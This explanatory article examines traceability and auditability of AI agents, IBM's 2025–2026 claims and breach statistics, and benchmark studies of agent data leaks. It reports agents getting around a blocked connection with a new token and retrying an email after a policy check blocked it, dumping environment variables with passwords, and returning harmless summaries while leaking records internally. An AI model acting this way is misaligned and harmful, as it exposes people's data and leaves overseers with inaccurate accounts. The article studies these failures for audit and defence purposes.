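# Traceability and Auditability of AI Agents, and the Risk of Data Leaks Without Them

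## What an AI agent does and what it means to trace it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools. The model takes in text and generates text in reply. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database, a web search or an email account. Companies use agents in customer support, where they look up order histories and issue refunds, and in software development, where they edit files and run tests. Because an agent acts, its mistakes have effects outside the conversation, and someone may later need to work out what caused a wrong refund or a misdirected message. Tracing an agent means following such an outcome back through the actions, data and people that led to it.

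### The agent loop

Most agents run on the same short cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI employee, describes it for the company's coding agent, Codex. A person states a goal. The harness, which is the program around the model, combines that request with standing instructions, a description of each available tool and some facts about the working environment, then sends all of this text to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, written in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

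The model only proposes tool calls, and the harness determines whether and how to execute them, according to the documentation of Qoder, a vendor of coding agents. This division helps with tracing because each tool call passes through ordinary code, which can record what the model requested and what came back. GitHub's command-line agent, for example, makes exactly one model call in each pass through its loop and logs a start entry and an end entry for that pass. The harness cannot record what an outside service does with a request after receiving it.

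The number of passes varies widely. According to the AI company Anthropic, an agent might take two or three to answer a question about which files a folder contains, but make dozens of tool calls to reorganise a module of code and update its tests. Bolin says a single message can lead to hundreds. Companies also define a "turn" differently. GitHub and Anthropic use the word for one pass, while Bolin uses it for everything from the user's message to the agent's final answer, so ten turns in one company's log may be one turn in another's.

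The model retains nothing of the task between calls, so Codex resends the conversation, including earlier tool results, at each pass. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted and unreadable to the user. The text an agent works from at step 200 is therefore a poor record of steps 1 to 199, and anyone who wants a good record of those steps has to write it separately. Many agents also have a longer-term memory, where they store notes in one session and can retrieve them in another, so something an agent stored on Monday may cause an action on Friday.

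An agent can hand part of a job to another agent, called a subagent. In Qoder's design, the subagent works with its own prompt and context, and its final output returns to the parent agent as a tool result. Someone who reads only the parent's history will see the answer but not the steps that led to it. The delegation chain is the sequence from the person who made the request, through agents and tools, to the service that acted.

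None of this arises with a chatbot that has no tools, because it only produces text, and the transcript is a nearly complete record of what it did. An agent also ends with a message (Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for"), but its work is the file on the disk. The message is only the model's description of that work, and it can be wrong.

Conventional software also differs from agents in following a path that a programmer wrote in advance. An investigator who has a payroll program's code and inputs can usually work out which branch it took, even from a log with little detail. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, which run models and tools along predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. An agent's code contains the loop and the list of tools, but the model's decisions during the run determine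 the path.

Running an agent again may not show what it did the first time, because language models generate text partly by chance. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust and security in multi-agent systems, names this lack of repeatability as an obstacle to traceability and compliance audits. The agent's surroundings also change, and a database may hold different rows the next day. Agents still differ from fixed programs only in degree, since a fixed workflow can also contain model calls whose wording nobody could predict, although an investigator can read the order of its steps from the code.

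### The customer email

The position paper *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary failure by a company's agent. In a slightly adapted version, an employee asks the agent to answer a customer's question about a bill. The agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed someone else's data. The complaint raises the questions of what happened, whether it was allowed and who was responsible.

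The email alone cannot show what went wrong, because several different errors could have produced it, and each needs a different fix. The database query may have been too broad and returned two customers' rows. The outside service may have sent back the wrong person's details. The agent may have included a note in its memory from an earlier customer's case, which can happen without an attacker. Or the employee may have typed the wrong account number, and the agent did exactly what was asked.

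According to Nian and colleagues, the three questions cannot be answered with confidence for most deployed agent systems. They base this on a comparison of published tools and frameworks and on a scan of six open-source projects for security weaknesses, which they treat as a proxy for weaknesses in record-keeping. They examined no commercial deployments and concede that companies may have internal records that outsiders cannot see. Their claim is therefore well founded for public software but an informed guess for companies.

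### Logs, traces and audit trails

A log is a list of entries that software writes as it runs, each with a time and a short description of an event. For the customer email, it might hold four lines: records read, service queried, draft written, email sent. A trace is the linked record of all steps in one agent run, and each recorded step is a span. A span has a beginning, an end and a reference to the step that started it, so a reader can tell which run a database query belonged to, even if forty others took place in the same minute. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following requests through software that runs on many machines, uses the terms "trace" and "span". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, treats OpenTelemetry as a foundation for recording agents but finds that it does not fully capture elements such as memory items, the claims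 a model generates or messages between agents.

To show that one step depended on another, an investigator needs provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what later material derives from it. Order in time is not enough, and Wang and colleagues do not count it as a link. The agent queried the outside service before it wrote the draft, but that does not show that the other customer's data came from the service. Software can log some connections directly, such as which tool call produced a certain output. Investigators usually have to infer whether that output changed what the model then wrote, and they may have to replay the run without it and compare.

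An audit trail is a record that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the operator can later check what happened. It may have the same format as a developer's trace, but it has different readers, such as a regulator or a customer's lawyer. They have no reason to take the operator's word, and will want to know how long the company keeps the record and who could have edited it.

### Traceability, auditability and accountability

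Traceability, auditability and accountability are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. A system can have one and lack the next. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through the actions, data and people that led to it. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to judge its conduct against a rule. It is accountable if an investigator can determine whether it complied and name who is responsible. Nian and colleagues, who divide auditability into five dimensions, argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. They use "auditing" only for the process of reconstructing what happened and judging it.

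Suppose the company logged every step of the email run: the query and its arguments, the rows that came back, the service's reply, the draft and the final send. An investigator can trace the leaked address to a single row in the database and the request to the employee. Now suppose the company requires a member of staff to approve any email containing customer data before it goes out. The log has no field for approvals, so it would look the same whether or not a colleague had clicked "approve" in another window. The run is traceable, but nobody can tell from the log whether it broke the rule.

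Nian and colleagues give this outcome its own value. When an auditor checks a rule π against a record L, the result is "comply", "violate" or ⊥ (undecidable). Let F be the set of fields that the rule requires, which here are the action, its time and the approval. Let S be the set of steps that could bear on the rule, including any approval step. If at least one field in F is absent from the record of every step in S, then π(L) = ⊥. Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, but it means that adding more entries with the same fields would not help. Nobody can later restore a field that the system never captured and that left no trace elsewhere, so a company has to choose which fields to record before the run, based on its rules.

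Adding the field solves only part of the problem. If the record of a run contains no approval step, either the step never happened or the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but otherwise leave the ambiguity unresolved. Whole episodes can also be missing from the record. In one variant of their case, the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content, and a person approved the second attempt. If the log contains only the query and the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary send from a retry that got around the check.

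The formal argument also covers only rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The recipient of the email would cite a different kind of rule, one against disclosing information that could identify another customer. Deciding whether a sentence does so takes judgement, and Nian and colleagues leave rules of this kind as an open problem. The company could substitute a cruder rule, such as allowing no email after a query that returned more than one customer's records, but the agent would then hold back some harmless messages. In this case a person reading the email can see the breach in a minute, but the question of approval remains undecidable.

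A system can also count as auditable even if nobody can account for a particular leaked email. Nian and colleagues define auditability through thresholds that each deployment sets for itself. One threshold is the share of relevant actions for which the record preserves the full delegation chain, and the paper offers no guidance on where to set it. If a company sets it at 95 per cent, the system can meet the threshold even though the record lacks the full chain for the leaked email. Even a complete chain only lists the employee, agent, tool and service involved. It does not normally include the contracts and job descriptions that determine whether the employee, the team that configured the agent or the vendor of the outside service must answer for the leak.

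### Observability, monitoring and explainability

Engineers who run agents already collect a lot of data for observability, the practice of equipping software so that its operators can see what happens inside it and find faults. Observability tools typically store prompts, tool names, durations and errors because developers need them for debugging. A developer who wants to know why the email tool timed out has little use for the approver's name or the category of data in the message. Nian and colleagues argue that a dashboard without such fields can fail an audit, however much else it holds. Their objection is to what current tools capture and how they protect it. Engineers can add an approval field to a span, so audit trails for agents will probably grow out of observability tools.

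Monitoring means watching a run as it happens and being able to intervene. A monitor on the company's agent might have held the email back, but the company would still have needed a record, since someone may later ask why the system blocked a message or who overrode the block. In the example, the recipient raised the alarm a day later, and what the company could learn by then depended on what it had stored.

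Explainability concerns how a model's internals led from particular inputs to a particular output. The three questions about the email require little of it. If the trace holds the query's results and the text of the email, an investigator can see that the other customer's row went into the prompt and that the same details came out in the message. Even a perfect account of the network would not show whether a member of staff approved the send. Explainability matters more when someone asks why the model included that row. Wang and colleagues class the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts as the model's own report, not as an observation of how it reached its output, so that reasoning may not answer the question.

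Official documents define these terms differently. The OECD's AI Principles treat traceability as a foundation for accountability and call for records that permit later inquiry into a system's outcomes. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, on record-keeping, requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically over their lifetime. In 2026, a group of researchers, developers and government bodies defined auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. This definition is broader than that of Nian and colleagues because it covers decisions, including the plans an agent rejected. It is also looser, because it names no rule for judging the agent's conduct and treats the agent's identity as a separate principle. The email run with every step logged but no approval field could count as auditable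 under the 2026 definition, but not under that of Nian and colleagues.

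## IBM's 2025 argument that untraceable agents raise the risk

In *AI agents in 2025*, published on IBM's website, Belcic and Stryker (2025) asked four IBM experts (Ashoori, Danilevsky, Gajjar and Hay) to respond to that year's popular claims about agents. Most of the article is about whether agents would live up to their publicity. Traceability comes up in a passage on complex tasks and again near the end, where the experts discuss governance.

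### What the four experts said

Ashoori starts with a mishap, asking what would happen if an agent connected to a dataset and removed a lot of sensitive records. In this example, the company's data is deleted rather than leaked.

Danilevsky is the most sceptical of the four about agents. She suspects they are mostly a new name for orchestration, the old practice of having one program coordinate others. She says "the scale of the risk is higher" for accidental leakage or deletion, because the technology can do far more than a person in a given time, and "in a way that we might not notice". She also says that technology cannot be responsible for anything, and Hay warns that a person in the organisation will have to answer for what the agent did.

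Ashoori then says the challenge becomes transparency and the traceability of everything agents do. An organisation has to know exactly what is happening and be able to "track, trace it and control it".

Gajjar wants companies to stress-test agents in closed environments before using them in high-stakes industries. She calls audit logs and ways to roll back an agent's actions integral to such use, and she expected progress on both during 2025 so that people could trace and fix problems quickly.

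No speaker explicitly says that a missing audit trail makes a leak more likely or more serious. Readers have to piece that argument together from the speakers' remarks. Belcic and Stryker did part of this themselves by drawing on several conversations and writing the sentences that connect the quotations. For instance, the phrase about accidental leakage or deletion is their lead-in to Danilevsky's remark.

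### The argument in steps

With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent can act on an organisation's data, and its actions may delete or disclose that data (Ashoori, Danilevsky).
2. An agent does more in a given time than a person, so one error can affect more data (Danilevsky).
3. People may not notice the error while it is happening (Danilevsky).
4. People in the organisation must answer for what the agent does, because software cannot (Danilevsky, Hay).
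5. People cannot control, correct or answer for actions that they cannot reconstruct (unstated, though Ashoori and Gajjar come close).
6. Therefore, an organisation must be able to trace everything its agents do (Ashoori), and an agent that nobody can trace carries a higher risk (unstated).

The second premise is true when agents are compared with people, but an ordinary script can also delete a million rows before anyone notices, although its steps are fixed in advance. Speed is also less of an obstacle to tracing than it seems, because the harness can record every tool call as fast as the agent makes it. Few employers have a comparable record of what a clerk read and copied.

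The third premise is that someone reads the log, or that software checks it and raises an alarm. Otherwise, even a complete log won't help a company's staff notice more than they would without one.

The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which is too strong. The recipient of the customer email could see the breach by reading the message. Investigators may also find what they need in the database's own log or on the mail server. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, without a record of the run, people will find it harder to correct the error and may be unable to answer for it.

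### Three meanings of "a higher risk"

The conclusion is ambiguous, and some simple notation helps to separate its meanings. Let *p* be the probability that an agent starts to leak data in a given year, *r* the number of records it exposes per hour, and *t* the number of hours before someone stops it. Let *h* be the harm per exposed record and *a* the cost of the aftermath, such as investigation, notices to customers and disputes over blame. The expected harm is then roughly

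*p* × (*h* × *r* × *t* + *a*)

Danilevsky's point about speed concerns *r*. Keeping records does not lower *r*, because the agent works just as fast with or without them. But without records, a leak could still be more likely, last longer or cost more to deal with afterward.

**Likelihood.** On this reading, missing records raise *p*. The link is indirect, since a log entry does not block a leak, but a company that sees in its logs that a query returned two customers' rows on a harmless occasion can narrow the query before it causes a leak. To test this reading, researchers would need to compare the number of leaks from similar agents with the same permissions, some with audit trails and some without. They could not rely on the companies' own leak counts, because a company without audit trails would find fewer of its leaks and look safer than it was. They could instead plant invented customer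 records in the databases and watch for them to appear outside the companies.

Here missing records increase a leak's duration, *t*, so the leak grows. Duration matters when the same faulty query runs with every billing question for a month, but not when a single email is misdirected, since the harm is done once someone reads it. Testing this would require comparing the time from first disclosure to discovery with and without audit trails, and knowing how each leak was discovered. If customer complaints revealed the leaks in both groups, the records did not help anyone notice them.

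**Aftermath.** On the last reading, missing records raise *a*. The company cannot tell whose data the agent disclosed, so it must either warn everybody or risk missing some of the people affected. Its notices go out late, and nobody can settle who was at fault. Case files could support this reading by showing what investigators were able to establish, and how many people the company notified compared with how many the leak affected. Of the three readings, this one needs the least evidence, because it follows almost directly from the purpose of keeping records. It fails only where other systems kept enough records to fill the gap.

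Hay's remark about responsibility fits the reading that traceability affects the aftermath of a leak. Danilevsky's remark about not noticing problems and Gajjar's about fixing them quickly better fit the reading that it affects how long a leak lasts. The article offers no data to support any of these remarks.

### IBM's more formal statements

IBM's *KI-Agenten* (2025), the German edition of a March 2025 paper by the company's AI Ethics Board, is more systematic. The board thanks Ashoori and Hay, among others, for their feedback. It attributes four characteristics to agents: people have limited insight into how they work, their choice of tools and resources is open-ended, this makes them complex, and their actions may be irreversible. It then lists risks and marks each as either new with agents or one that language models already posed and agents amplify.

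The board lists "unexplainable and untraceable actions" as an amplified risk, meaning that explanations, trace information and source attribution may be difficult to obtain, imprecise or unavailable. Its reason is that people find it hard to follow cause and effect through the many components that contribute to a final action. The board lists leaks separately, under privacy and intellectual property. It treats disclosure of confidential information to an agent's users as an amplified risk, and disclosure to other tools or agents as a new one. It does not present untraceable actions as a cause of either.

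According to the paper, IBM's consultants guard against leaks by giving each agent only the tools its task requires, running it with its user's permissions, and setting up filters against prompt injection and the unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information. They use records of each agent's actions and inputs to attribute its outputs, and examine whole traces to find faults and unnecessary steps. Records are therefore directly useful after a leak, and they help prevent leaks indirectly by exposing faults that can be repaired.

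IBM's AI Risk Atlas, an online catalogue of risks, has two relevant entries. *Unexplainable and untraceable actions risk for AI* warns that users and auditors will find it difficult to understand and trust a model, and that wrong explanations may lead them to trust it too much. It does not mention leaks. *Accountability of AI agent actions risk for AI* is closer to Hay's point. It says that unless people document decisions and assign responsibility, it may be impossible to determine who is liable for misuse or unexpected behaviour. This concerns only blame after an incident. Neither entry gives evidence of how often these problems occur.

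### What the breach reports measure

The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, conducts the annual study behind IBM's figures on AI and data breaches, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. For the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon's researchers held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025.

The best-known result is that 97 per cent of the organisations that reported a breach involving their AI models or applications said they lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 13 per cent of the 600 organisations, or about 78, reported such a breach, so the 97 per cent represents about 76 organisations. Another 8 per cent of the 600 did not know whether they had had one. The category covers AI models and applications in general, and IBM gives no separate figure for agents.

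This figure needs a comparison with organisations that had no AI breach. If nearly all of them lacked the same controls, the absence of controls would not explain who had a breach. IBM published no such comparison for 2025, yet it claims in its press release that ungoverned systems "are more likely to be breached" (IBM, 2025). It also claims that 60 per cent of AI-related incidents led to compromised data "as a result" of the missing controls. In the report's breakdown, 31 per cent of the affected organisations had unauthorised access to sensitive data and 29 per cent had a loss of data integrity, meaning that data became unreliable. These add up to 60 per cent, although respondents could choose both. If IBM got its figure by adding them, only about half of it concerns leaks.

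According to the next edition, IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five of 602 breached organisations reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92 per cent of those lacked proper AI access controls. Across the whole sample, 40 per cent used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, roughly 52 per cent of the organisations that reported no such attack would also have lacked controls.

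The gap between 92 and 52 per cent is consistent with access controls preventing breaches, but it has other possible explanations. A company that neglects access controls probably neglects software updates and staff training too, and any of these may have let the attacker in. Respondents also judged their controls in hindsight, and someone whose AI system has just been breached has good reason to call its controls improper. Each organisation answered the survey only once, after its breach, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

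Even proof that access controls have an effect would not show that audit trails do. An access control determines in advance whether an agent may read a table, while an audit trail records that it did. In the customer email case, the company could have logged the agent's every step and still given it access to all customers' data. It could also have logged nothing but restricted the agent to one customer's rows, which would have prevented the query from returning anyone else's. The two overlap in practice because both depend on identifying the agent, and access systems often log which agents they admit or refuse. But an organisation's answer about one doesn't reliably indicate whether it has the other.

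The 63 per cent without AI governance policies is an even less direct measure of traceability. It does cover all 600 organisations, but it combines the 41 per cent with no policy and the 22 per cent still developing one. *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Kessem, 2025), an article on IBM's website, reports that 63 per cent have no policies in place, without separating the two groups. Among the organisations with policies, 34 per cent regularly audited for unsanctioned AI. These audits look for tools that staff use without permission and need not involve any record of what an agent did. In the 2026 edition, the share without a policy was 68 per cent, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026).

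### Shadow AI and the cost of not seeing

Shadow AI, the use of AI without an employer's approval or oversight, is the closest thing in the breach reports to an untraceable system, because a company is unlikely to keep an audit trail for a tool it does not know about. IBM gives two figures for its added cost in 2025. The first compares organisations by their level of shadow AI. Those with a high level had average breach costs of USD 4.74 million, which is USD 670,000 more than the USD 4.07 million for those with little or none. The second compares breaches that involved a shadow AI incident with all breaches. Those involving shadow AI cost USD 4.63 million on average, about USD 200,000 more than the overall average.

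According to the report, organisations took an average of 185 days to identify a breach involving shadow AI and 62 days to contain it, compared with 181 and 60 days for breaches in general. Their own security teams and tools found 57 per cent of the shadow AI breaches, against 50 per cent of all breaches. If unseen tools made leaks much harder to notice, we would expect identification to take more than four extra days. However, the comparison leaves out breaches that nobody had discovered by the time of the study, and missing records may matter most for those.

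By 2026, the share of organisations reporting a shadow AI incident had risen from 20 to 43 per cent, according to ComplexDiscovery, and such breaches cost an average of USD 5.39 million. The average for all breaches that year was USD 4.99 million, so the gap had roughly doubled to USD 400,000. Ponemon recruits a different sample each year, so some of the change may reflect who took part.

One finding in the 2025 report relates more directly to the value of records. Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects logs from many systems and searches them for signs of an attack. IBM associates SIEM and similar analysis with breach costs about USD 212,000 below average, compared with about USD 190,000 below average for identity and access management. These figures cover breaches of every kind, and IBM considered each factor in isolation, so they cannot be used to rank the two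 measures. They suggest that logs are a useful defence when software actively searches them, but they are not evidence that unread logs help.

### The survey of technology executives

The figures directly about agents come from a different study, the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), which draws on a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026. Their organisations had average annual revenue of USD 14.4 billion. They expected to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38 per cent more than at the time of the survey, which implies an average of about 1,200 in 2026.

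These organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year. With about 1,200 agents, that is between four and five incidents for every hundred agents. IBM (2026), in the press release, defines an incident as an unintended or harmful occurrence that required human correction, which could cover a wrongly filed invoice as well as a leak. The organisations could report only the incidents they had detected, so better record-keeping might raise the number.

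IBM also reports that 37 per cent resulted in data exposure or security breaches, but it is unclear whether that is a share of all incidents or only of the high-severity ones, which took more than four hours to contain. The press release lists the figure under the 17 per cent of incidents that were of high severity, as does *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*, an article in the trade publication ITPro. If the figure covers only those incidents, an average organisation had about three data exposures or security breaches a year. In the full report, a chart shows the same categories beside all 54 incidents under the label "primary business impact", which would make the number about 20. The four listed impacts add up to exactly 100 per cent, so every incident in the group must have had a serious consequence. That fits the high-severity incidents better,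 but it is not conclusive. On either reading, the category includes security breaches that may not have leaked any data.

IBM claims in the release that organisations that build control into their AI systems have 25 per cent fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance. This sounds like the missing test of traceability, but it measures a bundle. The researchers scored each organisation on seven features:

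- ownership
- access controls
- activity monitoring
- override mechanisms
- risk assessment before deployment
- rollback procedures
- formal governance frameworks

They then treated all seven as signs of a single underlying capability. Activity monitoring is the closest of the seven to an audit trail, but its separate contribution cannot be determined with this method. It is also unclear from the release whether the 25 per cent refers to incidents per organisation or per agent, which matters because the better-governed organisations ran 16 times as many agents. That gap also suggests that the two groups differed in ways that have little to do with governance. The institute cautions that the relationships it describes are associations and do not prove direct causality.

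Its one detailed case is similarly limited. Banco do Brasil, a public bank, adopted a unified system for governing its AI, and the institute lists traceability and version control among the outcomes. The institute doesn't report how many incidents or leaks occurred before and after the system was adopted.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a log records a leak but doesn't prevent it. An agent with a flawless audit trail can still send the wrong customer's data. IBM's position moved in this direction in 2026, when the institute told technology leaders to shift "from reviewing what happened to engineering what's possible" before systems go live.

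Defenders of traceability can reply that preventive measures depend on records. A monitor needs events to watch, and engineers learn which limits to set from earlier failures. The institute also treats records as one condition among several, since it wants companies to refuse to deploy any agent that is not registered, owned, observable and stoppable. Gajjar's pairing of logs with rollback offers another reply, but it works better for some accidents than for others. If an agent deletes company records, as in Ashoori's example, the company may be able to restore them from a log of the changes and a backup, but it cannot undo a leak once a stranger has read the email. The objection therefore holds for leaks when a company only keeps records, because someone or something must also act on them in time.

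A related objection is that limiting access matters more than traceability. This is probably right if the aim is to make a leak less likely, since an agent cannot disclose data it cannot access. The countermeasures in the Ethics Board's paper also support this view. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* notes that IBM's 2026 breach report lists identity and access management among the most effective ways to reduce costs, but adds that the report does not establish causation.

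Access limits can't prevent every leak, however, because a useful agent needs some access. The company's agent had to read customer records and send email to answer the question, and it could have leaked a note from its memory without exceeding any permission. Records of the agent's actions are then the main way to find out what went wrong, and they can also show whether a limit worked. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) recommends that companies give agents tightly scoped permissions along with human attribution and auditability. A company that can start with only one of these, and worries mainly about leaks, has good reason to choose the permissions.

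Finally, IBM sells the kind of tools it recommends. On 18 June 2025, IBM (2025) announced that it expected to add audit trails for agents to its governance software, watsonx.governance, on 27 June. The Ethics Board's paper had already promoted the company's products for tracing and monitoring agents, and the article by Belcic and Stryker ends with links to IBM's agent-building software.

IBM sells governance software, but that does not make its argument wrong. The OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act also call for records, and neither the OECD nor the EU sells such software. IBM's commercial interest is a stronger reason for caution about its statistics. Outsiders cannot recalculate the results because Ponemon keeps the organisations' identities confidential and uses a proprietary method, and IBM chooses which results to put in a headline. IBM's claim that ungoverned systems are more likely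 to suffer a breach suits its business and went beyond the evidence it published in 2025.

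## How agents leak data

IBM's surveys count incidents and breaches but don't describe how data gets out of an agent. The path the data takes determines which record would show the leak and whether someone reading that record could have stopped it.

### What counts as a leak

A data leak happens when information reaches a person, system or place not authorised to have it, by attack or by accident. The main difficulty is deciding what is authorised. Companies usually authorise single actions, such as reading a table or sending an email, but researchers who test agents for leaks tend to judge the whole path of a piece of information from source to recipient. Many of them follow contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which someone first shared it.

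An agent that reads a password from a file can send it outside the organisation without ever putting it in an email. The harness sends every tool result to the model, so if the model runs on another company's servers, the password goes there too. Whether this is a leak depends on the organisation's rules. Its contract with the model provider may cover customer records, while its security policy says that production passwords must stay in-house. Under that policy, the password leaks as soon as the harness sends it to the model, even if no employee of the provider ever sees it.

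Showing data to a colleague who is not cleared to see it is also a leak, even if the data never leaves the organisation. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tests agent systems shared by a whole team. In one example, the human resources department may know about an employee's medical appointment, but a colleague trying to schedule a meeting should learn only that the employee is busy. The paper labels each fact by whether the task requires it and by which users may know it. Human annotators who checked these labels agreed on whether the task required a fact in 86.5 per cent of cases, and on who may know it in 80.6 per cent. Given this disagreement, a company that has never written down who may know what will often be unable to say whether a leak took place.

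If colleagues could have opened the data but nobody did, the incident is an exposure, which becomes a leak when somebody views the data.

The hardest case is a leak in which the agent is allowed both to read the information and to write to the recipient. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruiting coordinator who asks an agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to send a hiring manager an update about a candidate. The agent finds the candidate's background check among the recruiting documents and includes details from it in the update. An access control that examines one step at a time would block neither the read nor the message, because each is permitted. Only a rule that names both the information and the recipient can classify this as a leak.

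Even that rule can fail when information leaks in pieces. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents told to keep something private routinely disclose it by relaying another person's availability or by justifying their own actions. The other side can also infer the secret from a pattern of refusals and concessions, even if no single message contains it. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 144 cases, therefore keeps a summary of the private information each recipient has received before each step.

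### Access broader than the task

In the customer email case, a query returned two customers' rows when the agent needed only one customer's, and some of the other customer's data ended up in the email. If the trace recorded the query and the customer numbers of the returned rows, a reviewer could find the error by comparing those numbers with the account number in the employee's request. A check of the agent's final answer, the message that ends its run, would probably have missed the leak. That message might only have said that the agent had replied to the customer, while the other customer's details were in the input to the email tool.

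A database query can return a single row, but a recruiting file may contain the interview schedule and the background check on the same page, so the model has to leave out what the recipient should not see. Guo and colleagues measured how well agents do this by testing 12 combinations of model and harness on 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In a single run, the share of tasks with at least one leak to a forbidden recipient ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. Every combination completed more than 93 per cent of the tasks, so general incompetence does not explain the leaks.

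Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, worded the instructions to invite too much detail (for instance, by asking for a self-contained briefing), and withheld the privacy rules from the agents. Their results are therefore not estimates of how often agents leak at work.

In the study, Claude Opus 5 leaked on 43.6 per cent of tasks in the OpenClaw harness, 11 points more than in Claude Code. The type of data mattered even more. On average, the agents leaked 17.1 per cent of the credit card details and 29.4 per cent of the US social security numbers they were supposed to protect, but 76.5 per cent of booking details and 84.7 per cent of personal preferences. A filter that searches outgoing text for card numbers would mostly protect the data that agents already leak least.

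Closing one route to the data may also leave another open. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case from NordLayer, a security vendor, in which an employee wanted an agent to fetch pages from the company's internal documentation, but the company's official connection for agents appeared to block them. The employee asked whether a newly created access token would work instead, and it did. A log of the official connection would record only the failed attempt. The documentation system's log could record the new token and the pages the agent read with it.

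### Secrets in the prompt

In NordLayer's other case, a quality assurance engineer told a coding agent to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the agent to an access token for GitLab, a service that stores code, in a configuration file. The file also held production passwords, a token for a human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The agent read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to an outside AI service.

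The agent then came to a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It instead retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (named values that the operating system makes available to programs), which included more passwords. The model generated a warning, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and recommended replacing the credentials.

NordLayer is the only source for this account, and its own product, AI Scout, observed the session. The incident is technically ordinary, though, because the agent needed one line of a file and the tool returned the whole file. The passwords may also have been sent more than 10 times, because many harnesses resend the conversation on each pass through the agent loop.

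A trace listing the files read in each session would have shown the leak on the first day, without storing the passwords. The final answers would have been little help in most sessions, because the engineer had asked for code reviews, which didn't need to mention passwords. The session in which the model generated the warning was an exception, but by then the file had been going out for weeks.

### Messages between agents

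When agents divide up a job, they send each other messages that the person who asked for the work may never see. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) found a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation.

To measure how common this is, they wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario contained private fields, typically 29, and the task required about three of them. Any other field that appeared in a final answer, a message between agents or shared memory counted as a leak. Five models handled every scenario both as a single agent and as two agents, with a coordinator delegating work to the other. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

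Final answers leaked less often with two agents, in 27.2 per cent of runs compared with 43.2 per cent for a single agent. But messages between the two leaked in 68.8 per cent of runs and shared memory in 46.7 per cent. The gap between answers and messages appeared with every model:

| Model | Final answer leaked | Messages leaked | Answer clean, but messages or memory leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
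| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

Across all models, data leaked internally but not in the final answer in 41.7 per cent of runs. This is a share of all runs, including those with no leak, although El Yagoubi and colleagues present it as the share of violations that a check of final answers misses. Such a check would have missed about 61 per cent of the runs that leaked.

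A message between two of a company's own agents is arguably not a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues partly agree, and they distinguish between breaking a rule against unnecessary sharing, raising the risk of a later breach, and an actual breach in which data reaches an outsider or an unauthorised user. Their benchmark mainly measures the first, so the 68.8 per cent figure is how often agents shared more than the task required, not how often anyone learned something they shouldn't have. A smaller test, with 100 scenarios per model, comes closer to measuring actual breaches because the recipients were outside tools. Agents passed these tools sensitive data in 62 to 86 per cent of scenarios, and wrote it into their own logs even more often.

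The leak rate for internal messages is also uncertain. In tests of four popular frameworks for building agents, messages leaked in only 28 to 35 per cent of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher overall rate to scenarios that include an attack, but their own breakdown contradicts this. Messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of runs without an attack, 70.6 per cent with a weak one and 66.3 per cent with a strong one. In the smaller set of scenarios they used to test defences, the pattern reversed, and final answers leaked more often (48 per cent) than internal channels (31 per cent). The models tested are now old, and the study covers only pairs of agents. Still, a final answer without leaks is poor evidence that the internal messages had none.

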